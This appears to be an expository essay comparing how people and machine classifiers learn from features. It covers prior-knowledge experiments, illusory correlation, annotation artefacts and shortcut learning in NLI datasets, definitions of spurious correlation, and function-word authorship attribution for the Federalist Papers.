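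People usually find rules with "and" easier to learn than rules with "or", and the "alpha" groups did too. When the question was about inflating balloons, the "or" rule was easier, because people know that adults have stronger lungs than children and that a stretched balloon is easier to blow up. This knowledge cut the time needed to learn the "or" rule by more than two thirds. It also seemed to slow learning of the "and" rule about size and colour, but the difference of 11.1 trials fell just short of the 11.8 that Pazzani's test required for significance.

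In a second experiment, with 54 students, the rule was that only an adult with a stretched balloon succeeded. Knowledge helped here too, and the last mistake came at trial 8.9 on average, compared with 13.8 for "alpha". The students could work out from their beliefs that age and stretching were worth checking. But the same beliefs fit the rules in both experiments, so the students could not have deduced how the two features combined.

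Knowing which features matter reduces the number of possible ways to classify photographs. Four features with two values each give 16 kinds of photograph, which can be divided into two classes in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways. If only the person's age and action matter, there are four kinds of photograph and 16 ways to divide them.

Another of the experiments comes closer to the position of a classifier with many features that predict the label. During training, every stretched balloon was yellow and every dipped balloon purple, so colour and action predicted the answer equally well. Pazzani then swapped the colours to see which feature the students had used. Of those who predicted inflation, 26 had used only the action, none only the colour and 2 a combination. For "alpha", the numbers were 13, 8 and 7. (The paper gives a total of 54 students, but these counts add up to 56, and so does the sample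 that reproduces its test statistic.)

A logistic regression that started with all weights at zero would give colour and action equal weights, because they match on every training example. When the colours were swapped, the two weights would cancel out. The students avoided this because they already believed that a balloon's colour doesn't affect how easily it inflates.

Knowledge also affects what evidence people collect. In a version with written descriptions, 34 students had to click on a feature to see its value, and those who predicted inflation checked the colour less often. This saves effort, but someone who never looks at colour cannot find out whether it matters.

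Knowledge can be useful even when part of it is false. Pazzani wrote a program that starts from a belief that could explain the first successful example, keeps one hypothesis at a time and revises it only after a mistake. When learning the rule "adult, or stretched balloon", it made its last mistake at trial 3.9 on average with two true beliefs, 12.8 with one and 18.4 with none. With one true belief and the false belief that yellow balloons are easier to inflate, the average was 15.1, still better than with no beliefs. With two false beliefs it was 20.1, worse than with none.

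Background knowledge can lead people to make more errors when it fits the task badly. Pazzani describes an experiment by Nakamura in which people sorted flowers, some after learning that one kind attracted birds that fly at night and cannot see colour. The people who learned this made fewer errors than the others when a weighted sum of the features could separate the flowers, but more when no weighted sum could. Pazzani's explanation is that, in the second case, the categories contradicted the story about the birds more often.

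Even very general expectations about cause and effect may help people learn. Pazzani (1991) reports in *A Computational Theory of Learning Causal Relationships* that people learn causal relationships faster from examples that fit a general theory of causality. For example, neither dipping a balloon in water nor snapping one's fingers is known to help inflate it, but dipping at least acts on the balloon. According to a slide titled *Results of Experiment*, people needed 3.5 trials to learn that dipping leads to successful inflation and 7.6 to learn that snapping does.

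In *Models of the Effects of Prior Knowledge on Category Learning* (1994), Evan Heit studied how people combine prior expectations with what they observe. His participants read descriptions of people in an unfamiliar city. Some pairs of traits, such as being shy and avoiding parties, fitted common expectations, and others did not. The participants' later judgements followed the frequencies they had seen but were higher for the expected pairs. The best-fitting model treated prior knowledge as additional examples.

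In a simple version of this idea, a person whose knowledge is worth k examples, a share p of which show the pair, and who then observes it in m of n cases, estimates its frequency as

   (kp + m) / (k + n)

If someone expects 90 percent of shy people to avoid parties, and that belief has the same weight as 10 observed cases, then seeing 10 out of 20 shy people avoid parties brings the estimate to 63 percent. Seeing 1,000 out of 2,000 do so brings it to 50.2 percent. On this account, the belief outweighs the observations only until the person has seen 10 cases. It still shifts the estimate noticeably after a few dozen cases but hardly matters after thousands, provided that the person keeps count.

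### Correlations people miss and correlations they imagine

People are poor at judging how strongly two things are related when they have no theory to guide them. In *Informal Covariation Assessment* (1982), Dennis Jennings, Teresa Amabile and Lee Ross asked people to judge the strength of arbitrary relationships, such as the one between the two numbers in a series of pairs. The participants barely noticed weak and moderate correlations. Their average estimates did not reliably pass the middle of a 100-point scale until the true correlation was about 0.85, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

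One function word occurred 2.0 times per speech in one party and 1.6 times in the other, and its correlation with party was about 0.15. A reader without a list of words to count would be very unlikely to notice this difference.

Jennings and his colleagues also asked people to estimate relationships they did have theories about, such as whether someone who is honest in one situation is honest in another. This time people saw no data, and their estimates were much higher than the correlations psychologists had measured.

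A strong expectation can even make people see a correlation where none exists. Loren and Jean Chapman studied this in *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967). Clinicians used a test in which patients drew a person, and many believed that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes. The Chapmans showed students drawings paired with descriptions of the patients' problems so that no such link existed. The students still reported many of the same links as the clinicians, an error the Chapmans called illusory correlation.

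The 1969 follow-up, *Illusory Correlation as an Obstacle to the Use of Valid Psychodiagnostic Signs*, examined inkblot answers that clinicians then took as signs of homosexuality, which the profession classed as a disorder. Research had supported a few signs, but these had no obvious connection to the diagnosis, and clinicians seldom mentioned them. Students reported the popular but invalid signs and missed the valid ones, even when the valid ones were correlated with homosexuality in the study material. Someone who expects left-wing speeches to sound compassionate could make the same two mistakes when reading parliamentary debates.

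Relying on expectations can also protect people from bad data. Pazzani cites work by Wright and Murphy in which people with prior expectations were less influenced by a few atypical cases when judging correlations.

### When knowledge beats a formula

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a person rightly overruling a formula. A formula gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. Broken legs are too rare to have a useful weight in the formula, but anyone who knows what a broken leg is can predict its effect without any previous cases.

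Such exceptions seem to be less common than experts believe. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, compared experts with formulas across 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reviewed studies in which experts saw a formula's prediction and could overrule it. The experts generally would have done better to follow the formula every time, because they identified too many cases as exceptions.

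These studies mostly test how well people combine features, not how well they choose them. In many of them, people had selected the test scores or symptoms in the formula because they had reason to think them relevant. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that people are good at picking variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. Even formulas that gave every chosen variable equal weight often did better than expert judges. Training a text classifier, by contrast, determines which of thousands of words matter as well as how much.

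Leaving that choice to training can be dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system learned readable rules from patient records, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the pattern. Hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

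Suppose that a hospital gives patients with asthma intensive care, which reduces their death rate from 20 percent to 5 percent, and that 10 percent of its other patients die without intensive care. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict that patients with asthma die half as often as the others. If the hospital used this prediction to send patients with asthma home, their risk of death would rise to 20 percent.

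The project had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate than its simpler models. The researchers decided against using them on patients because nobody could tell whether the networks had learned the same rule about asthma, or others like it that nobody had thought to look for. Caruana and his colleagues later used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature:

   log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

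They also included curves for some pairs of features. A doctor can look at the curve for asthma, recognise the mistake and remove or correct it.

Doctors could do this because they had a belief about asthma that the model contradicted. Knowledge is a useful check on a model only for features that people know something about. Few people have any belief about which party should say "also" more often, so a political scientist reading the list of weights would have no reason to single out that word, even if its weight came from one talkative member or a change of clerks.

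### Patterns people learn without noticing

So far, people appear to need a theory to pick up a pattern, while a classifier can do without one. Research on language learning complicates this contrast. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, published in 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played infants two minutes of unbroken artificial speech made of four invented three-syllable words, such as "bidaku". There were no pauses between the words, so the main clue to where one ended was how well each syllable predicted the next:

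   P(Y | X) = frequency of X followed by Y / frequency of X

The probability that one syllable would follow another was 1 inside words and about one third between them. The infants afterwards listened longer to sequences that crossed a word boundary than to the words themselves, which shows that they could tell the two apart. Nobody had explained anything to them, and the syllables had no meaning. The infants were sensitive to the same conditional probability that appears in Im and colleagues' formula for the early training of a transformer.

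People also pick up patterns in function words, which readers pay little attention to. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) reviews evidence that infants perceive these words, although young children usually leave them out when they speak. In experiments with artificial languages, people learned a language more easily if its function words were more frequent than its content words, reliably predicted certain kinds of phrase and stood at the edges of phrases.

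Yang and colleagues found these properties in texts from 186 languages. Function words made up a small part of the vocabulary but a large share of the running text, and they attached to fewer kinds of word than content words did. In the median language, 95 percent of the function words examined stood at the edge of a phrase, compared with 58 percent of the content words. These figures depend on an approximate way of finding phrases, which the researchers admit reflects assumptions about English.

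They then trained GPT-2 small, an early language model that Jian and Manning also studied, on altered versions of English Wikipedia. The models learned grammar best from natural English and worst from text without function words. Shuffling the function words among their positions or moving them away from the edges of phrases also made learning harder. Both people and neural networks therefore seem to use function words as clues to sentence structure.

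The studies show that people register how function words are used, but not that they keep track of who uses them more. The infants learned a difference between 1 and one third, which is far larger than the difference between the two parties, 2.0 versus 1.6 occurrences in a speech of several hundred words. "The" also helps listeners whenever they hear it, because it signals that a noun is coming, whereas hardly anyone needs to guess a politician's party from it.

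In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), Arthur Reber had adults memorise strings of letters and told them only afterwards that a set of rules had generated the strings. They could then tell which new strings followed the rules with accuracy well above chance, although they could not state the rules. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau objected in 1990 that people could do this by remembering which pairs of letters had occurred together, and that they could report these pairs. How much of this learning is unconscious remains in dispute, but in either case people learned regularities for which they had no theory.

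People may therefore differ from classifiers more in what they can report and choose to use than in what they can register. Someone who has to name a speaker's party looks for reasons, and a faint sense that the speech uses "also" too often does not feel like a reason.

### What a fair comparison would require

Chaz Firestone set out conditions for comparing people with machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, published in 2020. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. A child may know a word but fail to pronounce it, and developmental psychologists do not conclude from the failure that the child does not know the word. Firestone argued that researchers should be as careful in interpreting differences between people and machines, whichever does worse.

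He recommended giving machines the limits that people have. Human vision, for example, is sharp only at the centre of gaze, so an image classifier that receives the whole picture at full resolution has an advantage that reveals little about how it recognises objects. Researchers should also test people under the machine's limits and, where the same test would be unfair to one side, adapt it so that each can show the ability being tested.

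One of Firestone's examples concerns images that look like abstract patterns to people but that a classifier confidently labels as ordinary objects. The classifier had to pick from a fixed list of labels, while people were free to say that they saw a pattern. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels and asked which one a machine had chosen. People picked the right label well above chance, which shows that the original comparison exaggerated the difference in perception. The result does not prove that people see the images as the classifier does, because guessing a machine's answer is a different task from recognising an object.

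The Riksdag study's comparison of annotators and classifiers does not meet these standards. A fairer test would let people and a classifier practise on the same few hundred labelled speeches, all cut to the same length, and then test both on new speakers. Replacing every word with its own random string would make the speeches as meaningless to people as they are to a logistic regression, so any advantage people lost would have come from their background knowledge. Counting words in running text is slow, so one group could see the frequencies of the thirty most predictive words as a bar chart. If that group came close to the classifier's accuracy, the annotators' difficulty would have been in finding and counting the words rather than in using them.

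## The view that these features are artefacts of the data

Many researchers would treat a feature like "also" as an artefact, a defect in the data that links a feature to a label only because of how the examples came about. On this view, a classifier that uses "also" to predict a speaker's party has learned about the dataset instead of the task. The Riksdag speeches are a poor source of clear cases, because nobody knows why the parties use the word at different rates. Researchers found much clearer cases in datasets that people had written to order.

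### Answers from the second sentence alone

In natural language inference, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise such as "Two dogs are running through a field" and a hypothesis. It must decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. A later collection, MultiNLI, extended the method to premises from many genres.

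Two groups showed that a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can do much better than guessing, even though the label describes a relation between two sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3 percent. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0 percent on SNLI with a neural network and beat the most common label on six of ten datasets.

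The workers' writing habits revealed the correct labels. Two quick ways to contradict a caption are to deny it, using words such as "nobody", "no" and "never", and to describe the people in the picture as asleep. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" and 88 percent of those of "sleeping" were in contradictions. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose or cause missing from the caption. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions probably encouraged both habits, because their example for the two dogs gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral sentence.

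Artefacts can also come from the way a computer assembles a dataset. In one of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, a program replaced words with possible paraphrases, and bad paraphrases often left an ungrammatical sentence such as "That is the way the system creations". The hypothesis-only model seems to have used grammaticality as a cue. Of 50 sentences it correctly labelled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of 50 it correctly labelled as not entailed.

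These results show that the cues exist, but models that receive both sentences might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The most accurate of the three leading models they tested scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7 percent on its hard pairs. They concluded that such models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap supports this, but a model that used only the classifier's cues in the same way would have scored close to zero on the hard pairs, because the classifier got all of those wrong. The model must have used other information too, most likely the premise.

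Models newer than those of 2018 still use these cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had three models write hypotheses from SNLI's original instructions. Classifiers given only these hypotheses were 86 to 96 percent accurate, compared with 72 percent on the hypotheses people had written. One of the models, GPT-4, used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

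### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many failures of neural networks come from shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

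A network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons illustrates the idea. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate the two: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

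Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. Pazzani's students faced a similar ambiguity with the balloons, but they already believed that colour was irrelevant. A network has no such prior assumption unless its design or earlier training supplies one, and its simplicity bias can favour the wrong rule.

This reasoning depends on knowing the intended rule, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is "in the eye of the beholder". Most people would agree on the rule for stars and moons, but they might not agree on one for parliamentary speeches. A political scientist studying ideology has reason to reject "also" as a shortcut, while an archivist who only wants to fill in missing party labels has no reason to object to it as long as it works on the speeches being labelled.

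### Why no single word should predict the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued that every correlation between a single word and the label in a language-understanding task is spurious, which removes the need to judge each word separately. Even "amazing" does not settle whether a film review is positive, because meaning depends on how words combine, and the writer may be negating the word or using it sarcastically. They therefore defined a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, each has a probability of 0.5 given any word.

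Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues modelled the departure as selective rejection. Suppose an annotator draws texts from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a text contains a certain word and has label 0, the annotator discards it with probability r and draws another. Half of the texts with the word have label 1, and the annotator keeps all of them. The other half have label 0, and the annotator keeps a share 1 − r of those. Among the texts with the word that remain, the probability of label 1 is

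   P(label 1 | word) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The probability is 0.5 when r = 0 and rises towards 1 as r approaches 1. If r is 0.1, the annotator keeps all 1,000 texts of one kind and 900 of 1,000 of the other, so the probability is 1,000/1,900, or 0.526. The model describes the result of an annotator's bias, not its psychological cause. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the probability at 0.526 but makes the bias easier for a classifier or a statistician to detect.

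To find such words, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share of a label, p̂, among a word's n occurrences with the share p₀ expected without bias:

   z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words. If none of them had any real link to a label, a test with a 1 percent error rate would still flag about 280. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests, and this raises the required z to about 4.96. For a word with r = 0.1 and two labels, the number of occurrences at which the expected z reaches that level is

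   n = ( 4.96 / (2 × 0.0263) )² ≈ 8,900

At that point the word would pass the test about half the time. The test can miss a strong bias in a rare word, but it detects even a slight one in a very common word.

For this reason, many of the strongest artefacts in SNLI are function words. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. "To" fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose, as in "to catch a stick". GPT-4 seems to do the same. In Proebsting and Poliak's data, 85 percent of the uses of "to" in its hypotheses and 89 percent of those of "for" were in neutral ones.

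The invented function word that one party used 2.0 times per speech and the other 1.6 times would count as an artefact too. The first party accounts for 55.6 percent of its occurrences, the same share that a rejection rate of 0.2 would produce, and over 108,000 speeches its z is 49. But Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to tasks meant to test language understanding. They accept that a system built only to classify film reviews accurately benefits from using "amazing". Whether "also" is an artefact therefore depends partly on the classifier's purpose.

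Gardner and colleagues also tested whether trained models respond to these words. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label it was most strongly linked to. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They then gave a trained model one word at a time, as either the premise or the hypothesis, leaving the other sentence empty. The table shows how much more probability the model gave the label for the high-z words than for the low-z words.

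| Dataset | Label | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | +14.7 |
| SNLI | Neutral | +7.9 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | +12.5 |
| RTE | Entailment | +2.2 |

The difference was smaller for RTE, an older inference dataset, probably because it is about a hundredth the size of SNLI, according to Gardner and colleagues. The comparison also used different models, ALBERT for SNLI and RoBERTa for RTE, so dataset size may not be the whole explanation. A single word on its own is a very unnatural input, and the researchers caution that the models may treat the same words differently in context. The test is good evidence that the models learned the links, but weaker evidence that those links determine their answers on ordinary sentence pairs.

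### Balancing the data

If artefacts are defects in the data, better data should remove them. One approach is to edit existing texts by hand and label the results again. Suppose a word occurs with label 1 in a share p of the original texts, and an edit that leaves the word in place changes the label with probability s. If s doesn't depend on the original label, the share in the edited texts is

   p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

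This equals 0.5 for any p if s is 0.5. If every edit changes the label, a word that favoured label 1 before editing favours label 0 to the same degree afterwards. Gardner and colleagues found roughly this contrast in two human-edited datasets. In a set of yes/no questions, the median s across words was 0.43, and almost all significant links between single words and labels disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as the originals.

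Another approach is to filter out examples that a simple model can easily classify. A similar filter, which kept only the SNLI examples that an earlier method had marked as ambiguous, removed many deviations, including those of common words. But Gururangan and colleagues had warned that filtering can create new artefacts. For example, deleting all contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

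Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot succeed completely. In their example, a training set has four texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the four pairs and then wrongly label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the same problem would return with longer phrases. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave the model nothing to learn.

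They also think complete balance would be undesirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. A model could not learn this from a dataset in which gifts caused joy and misery equally often. By this argument, some of the correlations that Gardner and colleagues want to remove are background knowledge that people use when a text leaves something out.

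### Which words BERT relied on

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, tried to measure how often a model relies on such words in full sentences. They trained BERT on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a dataset in which the model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They ranked the words for each label by local mutual information:

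   LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs with label y, p(y | w) is the share of the word's occurrences with that label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. The logarithm measures how strongly the word is associated with the label, and the first factor gives common words higher scores. Suppose "nobody" makes up one word in 10,000 and always occurs with the contradiction label, while "to" makes up 3 percent of all words and 40 percent of its occurrences are neutral. If the three labels are equally common, "to" scores about twenty times as high for neutral as "nobody" does for contradiction. The top 5 percent of each ranking therefore consisted largely of function words, negations, punctuation and numbers.

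Du and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the most influential word in each training example. This feature attribution method changes the input in small steps from a blank starting point to its actual value and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each word along the way. The most influential word was in the top 5 percent of the ranking in 25.3 percent of MultiNLI examples and 10.8 percent of FEVER examples. Du and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relied too heavily on shortcut words.

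The main text gives no chance baseline, so these percentages are hard to interpret. The top 5 percent of a vocabulary makes up much more than 5 percent of running text. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common, the most frequent 5 percent of 28,000 words account for about 72 percent of a text. Not all of these words would rank high for a given label, because many are more strongly associated with another. If the words that did rank high made up a third of that 72 percent, a word picked at random from the text would be in the label's top 5 percent about 24 percent of the time. The figure for MultiNLI could therefore be close to chance and the figure for FEVER below it.

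Another problem is that Du and colleagues applied integrated gradients only to the final part of the model, whose inputs are BERT's representations of the words in context. A high score for "to" could therefore reflect the surrounding sentence rather than the word itself.

Their finding about where the influential words were is more convincing. The most influential word was in the hypothesis in 76 to 96 percent of MultiNLI examples, depending on the label, and in the claim in 84 to nearly 100 percent of FEVER examples. Premises and evidence are usually longer, so a random word would tend to fall there. People wrote the hypotheses and claims for the datasets, so artefacts are most likely to be in those sentences.

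Du and colleagues then tried to make the model less dependent on shortcuts. They gave each training example a shortcut score b between 0 and 1. An example scored higher if one of its two most influential words was in the top 5 percent, and if the pattern of influential words had changed little since the first pass through the data. They trained a second model partly on the true labels and partly on the first model's probabilities, after raising each probability to the power 1 − b and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the first model gave the three labels 90, 5 and 5 percent, a score of 0.5 would change these to 68, 16 and 16 percent, and a score of 1 would make all three equal. This trained the second model to make less confident predictions on examples that contained a shortcut.

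| Test data | Original accuracy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.20% | 84.39% |
| MultiNLI, hard pairs | 75.38% | 77.12% |
| HANS, synthetic sentence pairs | 52.17% | 58.03% |
| FEVER | 85.10% | 85.46% |
| FEVER, first balanced set | 54.01% | 57.88% |
| FEVER, second balanced set | 62.40% | 65.03% |

Accuracy on the shifted data rose by about 2 to 6 points with no loss on the original tests. But the largest gain, on HANS, may have little to do with identifying shortcuts. When the researchers assigned the shortcut scores to examples at random, accuracy on HANS still rose to 55.28 percent, more than half of the full improvement. On the hard pairs, random scores lowered accuracy to 73.66 percent, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered there.

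In another test they planted a shortcut by adding an unusual quotation mark to 10 percent of the entailment examples in training. When every hypothesis in the hard test set carried the mark, a smaller version of BERT labelled all of them as entailment. After the change to training, it correctly labelled 30 percent of the contradictions and 18 percent of the neutral pairs. The test shows that a model can rely completely on a meaningless feature, but the mark was a far stronger and simpler signal than a small difference in the frequency of "also".

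### What "spurious" means

Researchers define "spurious" in several ways. A planted quotation mark is spurious under all of these definitions, but they disagree about ordinary words. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that such a correlation can still be stable and useful. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phases of the moon, so someone could predict one from the other, although neither affects the other.

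Bell and Wang found that very few machine-learning papers use a causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, would not be used by a person, or could cause harm. All four objections apply to the metal token in the X-rays. The word "also" in a Riksdag speech is something a person would not use, but only a test can show whether it fails on new data.

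Schwartz and Stanovsky compare three definitions of a spurious correlation from language research: a correlation that exists for no apparent reason, one that does not carry over to new contexts, and, following Gardner and colleagues, any correlation between a single word and a label. The first definition depends on what the observer can explain. The second can classify an obvious artefact as legitimate if the artefact also appears in the new context. For example, Proebsting and Poliak trained a hypothesis-only classifier on sentences written by crowd workers. It was 72 percent accurate on other sentences by crowd workers and 88 percent accurate on sentences by GPT-4. The cues carried over because GPT-4 had followed the same instructions as the crowd workers.

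### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examined Gardner and colleagues' definition with a small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence names a food, follows it with a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective such as "delicious" or "disappointing". The label is the sentiment of the whole sentence. Reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 describes how strongly:

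| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.2, a sentence about pizza has a 60 percent probability of being positive. "Pizza" is therefore informative, meaning that knowing the word is there changes the probability of the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentence positive. Because the label is invariant under this intervention (a deliberate change to one part of the text that leaves the rest alone), the correlation between "pizza" and positive labels is spurious in the causal sense. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α would be negative, and a classifier that had learned to rely on "pizza" would make more mistakes.

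Setting α to zero makes the food uninformative, but the other words still predict the label. Suppose 10 percent of positive reviews use a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing", and 20 percent of negative reviews do, as in "wasn't delicious". If the two labels are equally common, the probability that a review with a negation is positive is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 33 percent. For a review with a favourable adjective, it is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent. Neither figure results from prejudice or careless annotation. To bring both to 50 percent, reviewers would have to use negation in exactly half of positive reviews and half of negative ones.

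A realistic grammar has many more rules, and each adds more conditions of this kind. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will be correlated with the label in almost any real text, so a correlation alone cannot show that something is wrong with the data. A word can also matter without being correlated with the label. If reviewers negated half of their sentences, "delicious" would predict nothing on its own, but replacing it with "disappointing" would still reverse the sentiment.

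Deciding whether the label is invariant requires a causal model of how the text and label came about, and Eisenstein argues that building one takes knowledge of the subject. For example, someone has to know that an actor's name should not affect whether a film review is positive. Eisenstein's approach therefore brings back the judgement about individual words that Gardner and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

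Negation, the best-known example of an artefact, is a complicated case. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often does change whether it follows from the premise, so the label is not invariant to the word. Eisenstein acknowledges that neither of the two criteria distinguishes a negation from an adjective that carries the sentiment. The problem in SNLI was that the workers mostly used negation to contradict the premise, when "not" should also turn some contradictions into entailments.

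Gardner and colleagues' argument is still a sound warning about tests. If a classifier can reach 67 percent on SNLI without the premise, a high score is poor evidence that a model can draw inferences, whatever the cause of the correlations. Their statistical test is also useful for finding candidates, because any spurious correlation in the causal sense is still a correlation. In a large collection, however, the test flags so many common words that someone still has to decide which matter.

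Eisenstein's test must be adapted for the Riksdag speeches. In his reviews, the words determine the label, but a politician's party is settled before the speech begins. Removing "also" or even "tax cuts" from the transcript does not change the party, so the original test would count every word as spurious. Eisenstein notes that when the label causes the text, one has to intervene on the label. For the speeches, this means asking whether the same member, speaking in the same debate, would use "also" more often as a Social Democrat than as a Moderate.

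The answer would be yes if the party's speechwriters favoured the word, and no if the difference came from one talkative member or a change of clerks. Members who switched parties would offer some direct evidence, though probably too little to measure a small difference in one common word.

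## The view that these features are real signals people miss

Function words are the main evidence in studies of disputed authorship, although researchers who test language understanding often regard a function word that predicts the label as a defect. Writers choose their subjects, but few keep track of how often they use "of" or "to", so these habits can identify a writer when the subject cannot. According to *Authorship Attribution Using the Chaos Game Representation* (2018), the field assumes that every author's style has characteristics the author is unaware of. If groups of writers have such habits too, a classifier that uses "also" may have found a real difference between two parties that readers miss by ignoring the word.

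### The disputed Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published the *Federalist Papers* to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Later lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison name different authors for 12 of the essays. The two men wrote similarly. In their undisputed essays, Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's average 34.59.

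In *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963), the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace compared how often Hamilton and Madison used particular words. They wanted words whose rates hardly change with the topic, so they avoided words such as "war", which is common in an essay about the army and rare in one about voting, whoever wrote it. Their initial pool of 165 words included 70 very common ones, such as "the", "by", "also" and "upon", and the main analysis used 30. The best was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Later researchers have used other lists. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) points out that there is no authoritative list, and many studies use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in the texts.

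Suppose that an author uses a word independently and at a steady rate, h times per thousand words for Hamilton and m times for Madison. If the word occurs x times in an essay of w thousand words, it changes the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of Hamilton by

   x ln(h/m) − w(h − m)

The contributions of independent words add up, as the weights do in logistic regression.

"Also" was among the final 30 words. Hamilton used it 26 times in 94,000 words (0.28 per thousand), and Madison used it 80 times in 114,000 words (0.70 per thousand). When researchers pick a word because its rates differ, chance has probably exaggerated the difference, so Mosteller and Wallace moved the two rates closer together, to 0.31 and 0.67. If a 2,000-word essay contains "also" four times, the adjusted rates give odds of about 11 to 1 for Madison, while the raw rates would give 18 to 1. If the essay never uses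 "upon", that alone gives odds of about 290 to 1 for Madison, and the two words together give about 3,000 to 1.

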